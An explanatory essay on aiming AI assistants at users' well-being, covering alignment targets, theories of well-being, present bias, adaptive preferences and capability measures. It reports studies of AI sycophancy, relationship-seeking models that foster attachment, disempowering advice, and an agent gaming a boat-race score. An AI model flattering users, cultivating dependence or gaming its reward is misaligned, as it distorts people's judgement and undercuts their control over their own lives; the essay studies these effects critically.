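# Choosing Objective Well-Being Measures as Targets for AI Systems That Act for People

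## What does it mean to aim an AI system at a person's well-being?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built around a large language model, that answers a person's questions and carries out tasks for them. Aiming an assistant at someone's well-being means judging its work by how that person's life goes, as well as by whether it followed instructions. Philosophers use the word "well-being" more broadly than clinics do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses it to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. Health is plausibly only part of that. Being good for someone is also different from being morally good. Giving to charity may be right and help the recipients, but whether it makes the giver better off is an open question. Well-being over a long period is usually called "flourishing" when it includes health, relationships, competence and purpose as well as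 feeling.

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that the field has concentrated on preventing harm and should also take human flourishing as a technical target. The paper compares this with professional advice, where a client relies on a doctor or lawyer for judgement as well as for carrying out instructions, but keeps the final say.

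An adviser like that needs some standard of what is good for the client. Doctors have a fairly settled one, at least for the body, but nobody has one for a program that manages a person's free time and bank account. Development economists and psychologists have spent decades building measures of how people's lives go, mostly to compare countries and populations, and those measures are an obvious place to look.

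### From answering to acting

Assistants owe much of their manner to people's comparisons of replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers start by training a language model on questions paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question where it would otherwise just continue the text. Next they show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They ask for a choice between two because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, direct scores tend to be inconsistent. On these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a single number. In the usual version, if two replies have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that a person picks reply 1 is

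P(person picks reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

so that equal scores predict an even split and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of people will pick the higher-scoring reply. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Finally the assistant produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score as the guide) makes high-scoring replies more likely. The common name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF; "preference-based training" is a plainer one. Lambert notes that it is now one stage among several, since developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, and that the reward is "at best a proxy objective".

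The person who compares two answers under this method sees only the text, judges it that day, and is often reading a reply to someone else's question. This is a sensible way to find out which explanation of a tax form is clearer, but it doesn't measure anything that happens after the reply.

An assistant that acts for weeks with access to someone's money, calendar and messages changes that person's circumstances as well as what she reads, and the effects may take months to show. Raters could compare whole records of such work instead of single replies, but they would still be judging before most of the consequences had arrived. The person also doesn't watch every step. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that systems that work faster than anyone can direct them would have to make sound decisions by default, without explicit instructions and in situations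 nobody foresaw. Designers need to define what makes a decision sound before they can build such a system.

Suppose Ana, who has a job and attends an evening course, tells her AI assistant to cancel the course and fill the hours with paid overtime. The assistant can write to the school and her employer and rearrange her calendar within a minute. What would count as serving her?

### Gabriel's six targets

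A *target* is what developers train or instruct a system to bring about. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six possible targets, mostly with one person and one AI agent in mind.

An agent with *instructions* as its target does what the person tells it to do, so Ana loses her place on the course. The familiar danger is that the agent takes instructions too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Gabriel's modern equivalent is an artificial agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A developer might therefore prefer *expressed intentions* as the target, so that the agent does what the person means. Ana presumably wants the assistant to claim any refund she is owed, though she did not mention one. Gabriel thinks the gap between instructions and intentions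 is well worth closing, but that doing so is hard because understanding what people mean may require a model of their language, culture and institutions. Even if the agent understands an intention perfectly, that intention can still be based on bad information.

*Revealed preferences* are inferred from what Ana does rather than what she says. Her attendance is some evidence against her message if she has never missed a class, and evidence for it if she has skipped most of them. But many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, so the agent can choose among them only by making contestable assumptions about how rational people are. *Informed preferences* are those Ana would have if she were rational and knew the relevant facts. Using them removes many mistakes, but the agent is then acting on the preferences of a hypothetical Ana instead of the actual one, and even a rational,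 informed person might want something that harms her.

An agent that targets a person's *interest or well-being* does "what is best for me, objectively speaking", while one that targets *values* does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Gabriel turns to well-being partly to avoid well-known problems with preferences. People want things that hurt them, and people who have had little may learn to want little. He remarks that people disagree about well-being less than one might expect. Most accept a core that includes health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. Nobody can observe a person's interest directly, but researchers can collect evidence about what people think makes a life go well and about what actually does.

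He then gives two reasons that he considers more important. An AI system that served a person's underlying interests would not be imprudent or help her harm herself. And a system that respected human interests in a group setting would be less likely to harm other people.

The appeal to prudence holds only to the extent that the system is right about the person's interest. An assistant that is wrong about what is good for Ana would act imprudently on her behalf, perhaps more stubbornly than she would herself. The appeal to other people's safety depends on the "group setting", in which the assistant attends to everyone's interests and so has a reason not to harm anyone. If it works for Ana alone, her interest may not give it a reason to avoid harming others.

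Gabriel argues that a theory of interests is not enough on its own. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. Using an innocent person as a scapegoat to avert violence might be in a society's collective interest, but it could still be wrong. The theory also needs a way to settle conflicts between people and to decide whose interests count, including those of animals and people not yet born. It may also miss things that matter apart from anyone's interests, such as the natural environment. Gabriel therefore favors values as the target, meaning moral principles that can combine direction by the user with objective limits. He hopes to find principles that people of different moral outlooks could all endorse.

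These objections all concern matters beyond the person whose interests are at stake, so none of them shows that an assistant would be wrong to consider Ana's well-being when only Ana is affected. But Gabriel treats the idea that AI should not act against human interests only as a rough boundary on acceptable systems, alongside safety. Someone could accept that an assistant must not damage Ana's interests and still deny that it should advance them as far as it can.

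### What is good for a person?

"Best for Ana" has no agreed meaning, and philosophers usually sort the candidates into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, where what counts is that the wanted thing really happens, whatever one feels about it. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. (Some of them add that these things develop human nature, a view with the name perfectionism. Laukkonen and colleagues count it as a family of its own.)

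The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, which John Rawls made famous, where desire theorists, hedonists and objective list theorists disagree even when they know all the facts. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about everything else she could do, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. A desire theorist who requires only that desires be informed has to accept that this is the best life for her. A hedonist agrees if the counting leaves her serene and mathematics used to make her miserable, but disagrees if the counting bores her. An objective list theorist can grant both the desire and the serenity and still think that she is missing most of what makes a life good, such as friends and the use of her talent.

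The dispute affects whether well-being is a separate target on Gabriel's list. If an informed-desire theory is correct, what is best for Ana is roughly what she would want if she knew the facts, so aiming at her well-being is hardly different from aiming at her informed preferences. Well-being is a clearly separate target only if something can be good for her on other grounds. Gabriel acknowledges the philosophers who reduce well-being to experience or to desire, but moves on because the most widespread accounts include several goods that observers can check more objectively. This is a fair description of prevailing opinion, but it does not settle which theory is right.

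Economists had a practical reason for favouring desires. They can't observe pleasure directly, and it is hard to compare between people, but they can observe choices and rank options by what people choose and are willing to pay.

Objective lists are often criticized as élitist because they seem to allow that something can be good for people who neither like it nor want it. Defenders can respond by adding autonomy, the running of one's own life, to the list. They can also adopt a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. Or they can reply that a theory of what is good for someone does not by itself entitle anyone to act on it. A person can consistently believe that Ana would be better off staying on her course and that nobody, human or machine, has the right to keep her there.

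### Two meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" can describe either a theory of well-being or an indicator. According to an *objective theory* of well-being, some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. An *objective indicator* is a quantity, such as years of schooling or blood pressure, that someone can observe without asking people how they feel. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a handbook for statistical offices, sets people's own assessments of their lives beside "objective health, education and labour market outcomes". "Objective" describes indicators there and does not imply any theory of well-being.

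A measure can be objective in either sense without being objective in the other. *Subjective Measures of Well-being* (Veenhoven, 2004) distinguishes what an indicator measures from how researchers measure it. A researcher can check a person's bank account to learn her wealth or ask her how wealthy she thinks she is, and can gauge happiness by asking people or by counting suicides. The suicide count is an objective indicator, but a hedonist, who believes that only how life feels matters, could consistently use it. Similarly, an economist who identifies well-being with the satisfaction of desires may track income because money buys what people want.

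*Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (Alexandrova, 2016) describes psychologists who take well-being to be good functioning: competence, close relations with others, achievement and meaning. This comes close to an objective list, but they measure it by asking people how they are doing in each respect.

Someone can compile hard figures on well-being without holding an objective theory of it, and can hold an objective theory without having hard figures. This matters when an *operator*, the company or organisation that sets what an assistant pursues, claims that its standard is objective. The operator may mean only that its numbers came from records, and we cannot tell from records whether the things counted are what makes a life good.

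### Theory, measure and target

A theory of well-being states what is good for a person. A *measure* is a rule that turns facts or answers about a life into a score or a ranking. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls the thing one hopes to measure a "construct" and illustrates how it differs from a measure with temperature and the thermometer, and with mathematical ability and the mathematics exam. Thermometers are now so good that hardly anyone thinks about the difference, but every student thinks about it with exams. Well-being is far more like mathematical ability than like temperature. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that researchers cannot observe such constructs and have to infer them from things they can observe. Each step requires assumptions, and the result may not match what they had in mind.

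The mismatch becomes more serious once a system acts on the measure. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show, are the standard example. Their operators want to show people things of value to them and use engagement, such as clicks, as a proxy. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) reports that many critics consider engagement a poor proxy. Even if the theory that people should get something of value is sound and the clicks are counted accurately, the system can still go wrong because clicks do not track value.

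According to *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), research on optimisation mostly assumes that the quantities in a problem are well defined and measurable, and focuses on methods of solution. Designers who start from well-being have to be more explicit about what they are optimising. *Developing and Evaluating a Design Method for Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a method in which the designer first works out what well-being consists of for the people concerned, then finds criteria that surveys, interviews or experiments can check, and only then builds those criteria into what the system optimises.

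That last step, turning a measure into a target, requires deciding how the assistant should use the measure. An operator with a good measure of health could instruct an assistant to raise the user's score as high as possible, to do nothing that takes the score below some minimum, or only to tell the user how a plan is likely to affect the score. These assistants would treat Ana very differently, even though the theory and the measure are the same.

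### Ana's three options

Suppose Ana's assistant uses a measure with three parts, income, education and health, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Before it writes to anyone, it estimates her expected scores under three plans. In plan A, it does what she asked. In plan B, she keeps the course and works no overtime. In plan C, which she did not mention, she works half the overtime and takes a slower version of the course. Ana and the figures are invented for illustration.

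| Plan | Income | Education | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cancel the course and work | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B: keep the course | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C: half the overtime and a slower course | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

These are expected scores, which are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Ana could still return to study next year under plan A, even with an expected education score of 0.30.

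Each plan beats each of the others in at least one column. Plan A has the highest income and the lowest education and health. Plan C beats plan B on income, loses to it on education, and ties with it on health. Ranking the three therefore requires a rule for how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, which the table does not give.

The columns also suit some theories better than others. An objective list theorist could read them as three items from the list, but would probably ask why friendship and autonomy are missing. A hedonist would treat them as, at most, evidence about how Ana's days will feel. A desire theorist would want to begin with the fact that Ana asked for plan A, which isn't in any of the columns.

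## Why not simply give people what they ask for?

Ana told her assistant to cancel her evening course and fill the hours with overtime. The simplest policy is to do as she asked, and the case for it is good.

Ana knows things about her life that the assistant doesn't, such as whether the course bores her, whether she can stand more evenings at work and whether the rent is late. None of this appears in a table of income, education and health. Her request is also easy to observe. If an operator promises to do what users ask, anyone can compare the request with what the assistant did. A promise to do what is good for users is much harder to check. And carrying out the request treats Ana as the person in charge of her own life.

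The economist Robert Sugden builds a theory on an idea close to this last one. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he objects that economists usually address their advice to an imaginary benevolent ruler who decides what would be best for everyone. Sugden instead addresses the people themselves and asks what arrangements each of them could accept. He argues that everyone has an interest in opportunity, which means being able to get whatever they turn out to want, on terms others will agree to, even if their wants are unstable or inconsistent. On this view, someone who resolves at noon to eat less and orders cake in the evening still has an interest in cake being on sale, and we don't have to work out which was her real preference.

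No experiment on human error could refute this view, because Sugden doesn't claim that people's choices make them better off. But his view covers only which options should be open to Ana. Her assistant also has to decide whether to mention plan C, and whether to ask the school about a refund or look for overtime that leaves her weekends free. Similarly, a lawyer who filed whatever a client dictated would leave the client's opportunities intact and could still serve the client badly.

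In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a ranking of alternatives based on everything the person thinks relevant, which can include duties and other people's needs. If Ana wants the overtime to pay her brother's rent, getting it may help him and leave her worse off. Hausman therefore denies that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. He still thinks preferences are good evidence of what benefits people, provided those people are considering their own interests, know the relevant facts and judge competently.

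If Hausman is right, we can treat Ana's request like any other evidence and ask when it is reliable. A desire theorist would not describe the request as evidence, but still has to decide which of a person's wants to count when they conflict, as they often do.

### Present bias

Suppose a task costs a person 7 units of effort on the day she does it and brings her 10 units of benefit some time later. Economists have a standard model of someone who gives extra weight to the present, which David Laibson made popular in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). The person counts whatever happens today at full value and multiplies everything later by a fraction β:

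value as seen today = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what she gains or loses today, and u₁, u₂ and so on are later gains and losses. (The full model also discounts each further period a little, which makes no difference to the point.) Let β be 0.6. When she plans the task a week ahead, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so both shrink:

0.6 × (10 − 7) = 0.6 × 3 = 1.8

The result is above zero and she decides to do it. On the day, the effort is in the present and only the benefit shrinks:

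(0.6 × 10) − 7 = 6 − 7 = −1

Now she refuses, although she has learned nothing new. With these numbers, she will plan any task whose benefit exceeds 7, but when the day comes she will do it only if the benefit exceeds 7 ÷ 0.6, or about 11.7. She will therefore plan tasks with benefits between 7 and 11.7 but not do them.

A user might say on Sunday that she wants to attend Thursday's class, then say on Thursday evening that she doesn't. What she asks for depends on when she is asked, and an assistant that learns only from what she does on the day will conclude that she doesn't want to go. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguish people who foresee their own refusals from people who don't. Someone who foresees the refusal would give up as much as 1.8 units on Sunday for an arrangement that makes her go, such as telling her assistant to ignore any cancellation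 on Thursday. Whether the assistant should then obey the Sunday instruction or the Thursday one is a question about authority that the arithmetic doesn't settle.

Present bias is also hard for an observer to recognise. Ana might cancel on Thursday because she has a fever, or because last week's class was useless. An assistant that saw only the plan and the cancellation could not tell whether she had a good reason or was showing present bias.

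### Wanting less because one has had less

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable. In it he describes how people come to want less of what they cannot have, which he calls adaptive preference formation. Someone who judges well-being only by satisfied wants has to say that the fox lost nothing, since he no longer wanted the grapes.

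Elster objects to preferences that adapt to a person's circumstances only when the person didn't intend the change. Someone who knows she will never be able to travel may deliberately cultivate an interest in local history, and he regards this as compatible with running one's own life. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. A preference that adapted to a lack of options tends to reverse when the options return, whereas a person who has lived in a city and disliked it will probably still dislike it when a cheap flat comes up there.

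In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen applies the idea to poverty. He observes that people who have long been deprived, such as beggars, landless labourers and wives dominated by their husbands, often train themselves to enjoy small mercies and to want only what looks feasible, because this makes life bearable. If we then judge their lives by how far they get what they want, we miss much of their deprivation. An assistant that only fulfils requests would likewise do the least for users who had learned to ask for the least, even if their circumstances had since improved.

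Suppose that Ana's family always told her that studying was for other people. Her message would read the same as one from someone who had tried the course and found it dull. That history is a reason to examine the request more closely, but it doesn't show that the request is bad for her. Adaptation can also be healthy, as when a pianist who loses the use of a hand comes to love teaching. Elster's contrast between adaptation and learning suggests a rough test. The assistant could tell Ana about a funded place on the course, if there is one, and see whether she still wants to leave. If she changes her mind, that would suggest that a lack of options had shaped her request. If she still refuses, that would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since someone who has spent years not expecting a thing may need more than one offer before she takes it seriously.

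### The inconsistent-preference model

People often regret the time they spend on social media. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that this would remain true even if the companies had the best intentions, though people commonly blame the companies for caring more about advertising than about users. The researchers imagine a platform whose owners want to benefit its users but can observe only what those users do.

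Each user in their model decides in two ways. One is impulsive and responds to whatever is on the screen, while the other looks ahead and weighs the next item against other uses of the time. After each item, there is some chance that the user moves to the next one on impulse, without weighing the choice. This chance is higher for some content, much as it is higher for crisps than for salad.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows the difficulty. A user opens a feed for one item that she values at 5, perhaps news of a friend. Each further item has a net value of −1 to her, counting the time it takes. After each item, she continues on impulse with probability p and otherwise stops. On average she sees p ÷ (1 − p) further items, so a visit is worth 5 − p ÷ (1 − p) to her.

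| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average items per visit | Value of a visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 |

When the platform moves from the top row to the middle one, visits more than double in length, but each is worth only a quarter as much to the user. Its engineers see the longer visits and may reasonably conclude that users like the new feed. If they continue to the bottom row, the user can foresee that opening the feed will leave her worse off, so she deletes it and her engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and his colleagues derive both patterns from the full model. People can have long sessions that do them little good, and a platform can raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit.

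More engagement can also mean that users are better off. If the first item were worth 8 instead of 5, users would have more reason to visit, and visits would increase. So the platform can't tell from engagement figures alone which change it has made. It also has to know whether people stayed because they valued the content or because they found it hard to stop.

An operator that judges its assistant by messages sent or returning users is in the same position. It can also ask people what they think of the assistant, which seems better than counting clicks.

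### What people approved of and what it did for them

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, question the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the assumption for tasks where success is immediately visible, such as writing working code, but doubt it for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a person wants to hear is often not the most useful one. Several experiments now provide evidence on this question.

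People like an assistant that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users excessively. They tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

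In an experiment with 800 people in the United States, each participant recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Compared with people who talked to the disapproving model, those who talked to the endorsing one judged themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends, both on seven-point scales. They also rated the model's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back to it. The effects on judgement were larger among another 1,605 people, who read replies about imaginary conflicts. Endorsing replies raised their sense of being in the right by 1.5 to 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

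If raters behave like these participants, a developer who trains on their choices will get a more flattering assistant. It is less certain that flattery made anyone's life worse. The study compared the flattering model with a disapproving one, so we can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. (Cheng and colleagues had found that readers often took neutral replies as endorsement.) The outcome was also only an intention to make amends with someone else, and the researchers did not follow participants to see how their relationships turned out. Making amends is probably good for most people who have behaved badly, but some participants may have been right not to apologise in their real quarrels.

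*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 adults, representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while a control group spent the same time chatting with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also picked up some suggestions. People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% followed even advice that the researchers' software had graded as high-stakes.

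The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with an interval that included zero. People who had followed the advice reported larger gains than people who hadn't, but so did people in the hobby group who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. Acting on almost any suggestion may improve people's well-being a little, or people who were already prepared to make changes may both act more and feel better.

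An operator that measured success by whether people followed its advice would have counted a gain of 16 percentage points where the questionnaires found none. The trial does not show that AI advice is useless, because everyone in it talked to an AI and it had no comparison group that got advice from a friend or no advice at all. Two or three weeks is also early to judge advice about a career. People also do not follow AI advice unconditionally. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

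Repeated use changes what people approve of. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They added an adjustable signal to the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". A more relationship-seeking model joked, claimed feelings, disclosed things about itself and acted invested in the user. Each participant talked to a model set to one of five signal strengths, from cold to very warm.

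After the first conversation, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because participants had tired of the warmer versions and grown to like the colder ones. A developer who compared the two after a single conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. Participants never found the warmer versions more helpful.

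Attachment, by contrast, grew. Averaged over the month, users of the warmer models reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness increased from week to week while their feeling that the AI understood them declined. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern, though the statistical evidence for that figure is fairly weak. People who showed the pattern are somewhat like Kleinberg's users who keep scrolling after they stop benefiting.

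After a month, users of warm and cold models scored the same on standard questionnaires about emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health showed no statistically reliable difference (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average benefit or harm over the month unlikely, but they don't rule out harm to a few vulnerable people.

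### How users rated the conversations that could disempower them

Experiments are small compared with the actual use of assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured potential for disempowerment. They had a language model grade each conversation from "none" to "severe", and checked its grades against those of human readers.

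Severe cases were rare. In its own summary of the research, Anthropic puts severe potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements at 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. In a typical case, the assistant wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, which the user then apparently sent word for word. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script without being pushed, and the assistant provided it.

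The researchers also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this held for all three kinds. It was below average when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's value judgements or sent its words and come to regret it, but it stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

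The method produces some of this pattern, so it is less direct evidence than it seems that people approve first and regret later. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, such as a user writing that a message "wasn't me", and people who write this are likely to press thumbs down. For false beliefs, they looked for actions based on a mistaken view of the facts, which need not involve regret. People who choose to leave ratings may also be unusual. Sharma and colleagues consider that the high ratings may reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else, which some people may still have on reflection.

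The finding about false beliefs still matters, because waiting longer to ask for a rating won't help if the person never discovers the mistake. An operator would need some way to check the facts directly.

### Informed preferences as a repair

One natural response is that an assistant should go by a person's informed preferences, one of Gabriel's six targets, rather than their wants of the moment. The philosopher Peter Railton developed a careful version of this idea in *Facts and Values* (1986). On Railton's account, Ana's good depends on what a fully informed and clear-thinking Ana would want the actual Ana to want. This avoids some silly results, since a fully informed Ana would have no use for an encyclopaedia but could still want the actual Ana to have one.

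Information helps when people ask for something without knowing the relevant facts. If Ana doesn't know that the school offers a slower course, telling her is clearly better than not telling her, and it may change her request.

It does much less for present bias. The person in the example knew that the task would cost her 7 and return 10, and she still refused it on the day. To conclude that she would accept it, we have to suppose that she is also rational and that being rational means giving later amounts full weight. β then rises from 0.6 to 1, and the task is worth 3 whenever she considers it. This may be a reasonable standard of prudence, but we would be supplying it ourselves. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden make this objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices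 assume that each person has a consistent, rational chooser hidden inside, and that psychology gives us little reason to believe this.

Adapted preferences can also survive full information. Sen's labourer may know that other people eat better. If we imagine that she has also vividly experienced the life she never had, we are asking about someone with a different history. Connie Rosati similarly argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that learning what many different lives are like from the inside would change a person so much that it is unclear why her verdict should have authority over the person she was before. Even if the information doesn't change what she wants, we may still doubt that it is good for her, as with the fully informed mathematician who counts blades of grass.

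In their experiment on flattery, Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Readers trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. The researchers did not tell anyone that the reply was flattering, so readers were far from fully informed, but the result suggests that people can know a relevant fact without correcting for it.

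Doing what a hypothetical Ana would ask is also harder in practice. The original case for doing what Ana asks was that she knows her life and anyone can observe her request. A hypothetical request can't be observed, so the assistant would have to predict it. If the assistant based that prediction on its own view of what sensible people do, neither Ana nor the operator could easily tell.

An assistant can avoid most of this by giving the information to the actual Ana. It can describe plan C, mention the refund deadline and ask again on another day. This deals with ignorance and may reveal a passing mood or an expectation that was too low. The result is a preference she actually holds, though it may still be present-biased or adapted to what she has had.

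### Does a bad proxy make the case for an objective one?

The evidence is strong enough to reject momentary approval as a general guide to how well people's lives go. People rated flattery higher even though it made them less willing to mend a quarrel, and their preference for a warm companion was much stronger on the first day than on the twentieth. Most of these results concern advice and companionship, and the effects are often modest. Asking people which answer they prefer is still a good method for tasks like filling in a tax form or writing working code.

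These studies don't show that an assistant should be guided by objective measures instead, because none of them compared such an assistant with one guided by approval. To find out how people were doing, the researchers mostly asked them again with better questions. Luettgau and Kirk both used questionnaires about mood, anxiety and social life, and Sharma's standard was the user's own values. Someone who still favors relying on preferences could accept every result and propose asking at a better time. For example, an operator could collect ratings after many sessions, since Kirk's ratings from the twentieth session were more informative about lasting appeal than those from the first. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose in advance whether they want an assistant that executes, thinks with them or challenges them, which is also a way of asking people what they want.

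The better argument for objective indicators is that people can suffer losses without noticing. Users who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first with AI while their expertise gradually eroded. A test of their skill would detect that erosion more directly than a satisfaction survey, which could easily miss it.

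That is a reason to include such indicators in the evidence, but not to base the decision on them alone. In Ana's table, plan B scores higher than plan A on education even if the course is worthless or she has good reasons to leave, so an assistant that aimed at education would keep her enrolled anyway. To show that it served her better, someone would have to compare it with an assistant that told her the facts, asked her more than once and then did what she said.

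## How do development indices turn capabilities into numbers?

Many of the measures that governments and aid agencies use to decide who counts as poor come from an argument by Amartya Sen. He equally distrusted people's income and whether their wants were satisfied as guides to how well they were doing.

### What a person is able to do and be

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen considers what a bicycle does for its owner. It gives most people a way to get around, but someone who can't use her legs may own the same bicycle and be unable to ride it. An economist who compared only incomes or possessions could find the two owners equally well off.

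In the capability approach, a "conversion factor" is anything that affects how much a person gets out of a good. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) describes personal factors, such as metabolism or being able to read; social factors, such as norms about what girls may do; and environmental factors, such as climate. For example, a bicycle is much more useful in the Netherlands, which has many cycle paths, than in a desert.

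Sen argues that asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem. People who have long been deprived may have adapted to their deprivation. Being pleased with one's life also differs from judging, on reflection, that it is valuable. A campaigner may be angry most of the time and still not want to swap her life for a calmer one.

Sen therefore looks at something between the goods people own and the satisfaction they feel. A *functioning* is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or studying. A *capability* is a functioning that is really open to her, whether or not she chooses it. He writes the relation between goods and functionings as

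b = f(c(x))

where x is the goods a person has, c turns goods into useful characteristics (a bicycle into transport), f is the way this particular person can use them, and b is the resulting bundle of functionings. The two bicycle owners have the same x and the same c but a different f. If we collect every bundle b that a person could reach, by choosing among the goods she can get and the ways she can use them, we have her capability set.

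Ratti and Graves repeat a standard example of why the whole capability set matters. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, so their functionings are alike in that respect, but the person who fasts could eat.

The set consists of bundles instead of single options because listing Ana's options one by one would overstate her freedom. She can attend her evening course or work overtime every evening, but she can't do both.

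### Nussbaum's list, and why Sen has none

Anyone who judges well-being by what people can do must decide which of those things matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, lists ten "central capabilities" in *Creating Capabilities* (2011).

| Capability | What a person should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and adequately housed |
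| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, make her own sexual and reproductive choices |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think, imagine and create, with an education that makes this possible |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and form attachments without being crippled by fear |
| Practical reason | Form her own idea of a good life and plan for it |
| Affiliation | Live with and for others, and be treated with equal dignity |
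| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms |

Nussbaum wants governments to secure a minimum level of all ten capabilities for every citizen. She doesn't let a surplus in one make up for a shortfall in another, so a state can't excuse a lack of safety by pointing to its good schools.

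Sen has always declined to endorse such a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he says he doesn't object to listing capabilities for a given purpose, only to a single fixed list that theorists draw up without public discussion. The right list depends on its purpose, since a study of hunger and a study of disability need different ones. It also changes with circumstances. Sen observes that people assessing poverty in India at independence in 1947 could reasonably concentrate on basic schooling and health, but internet access later became important to everyone there. He also thinks that arguing about what to include helps a society find out what it values.

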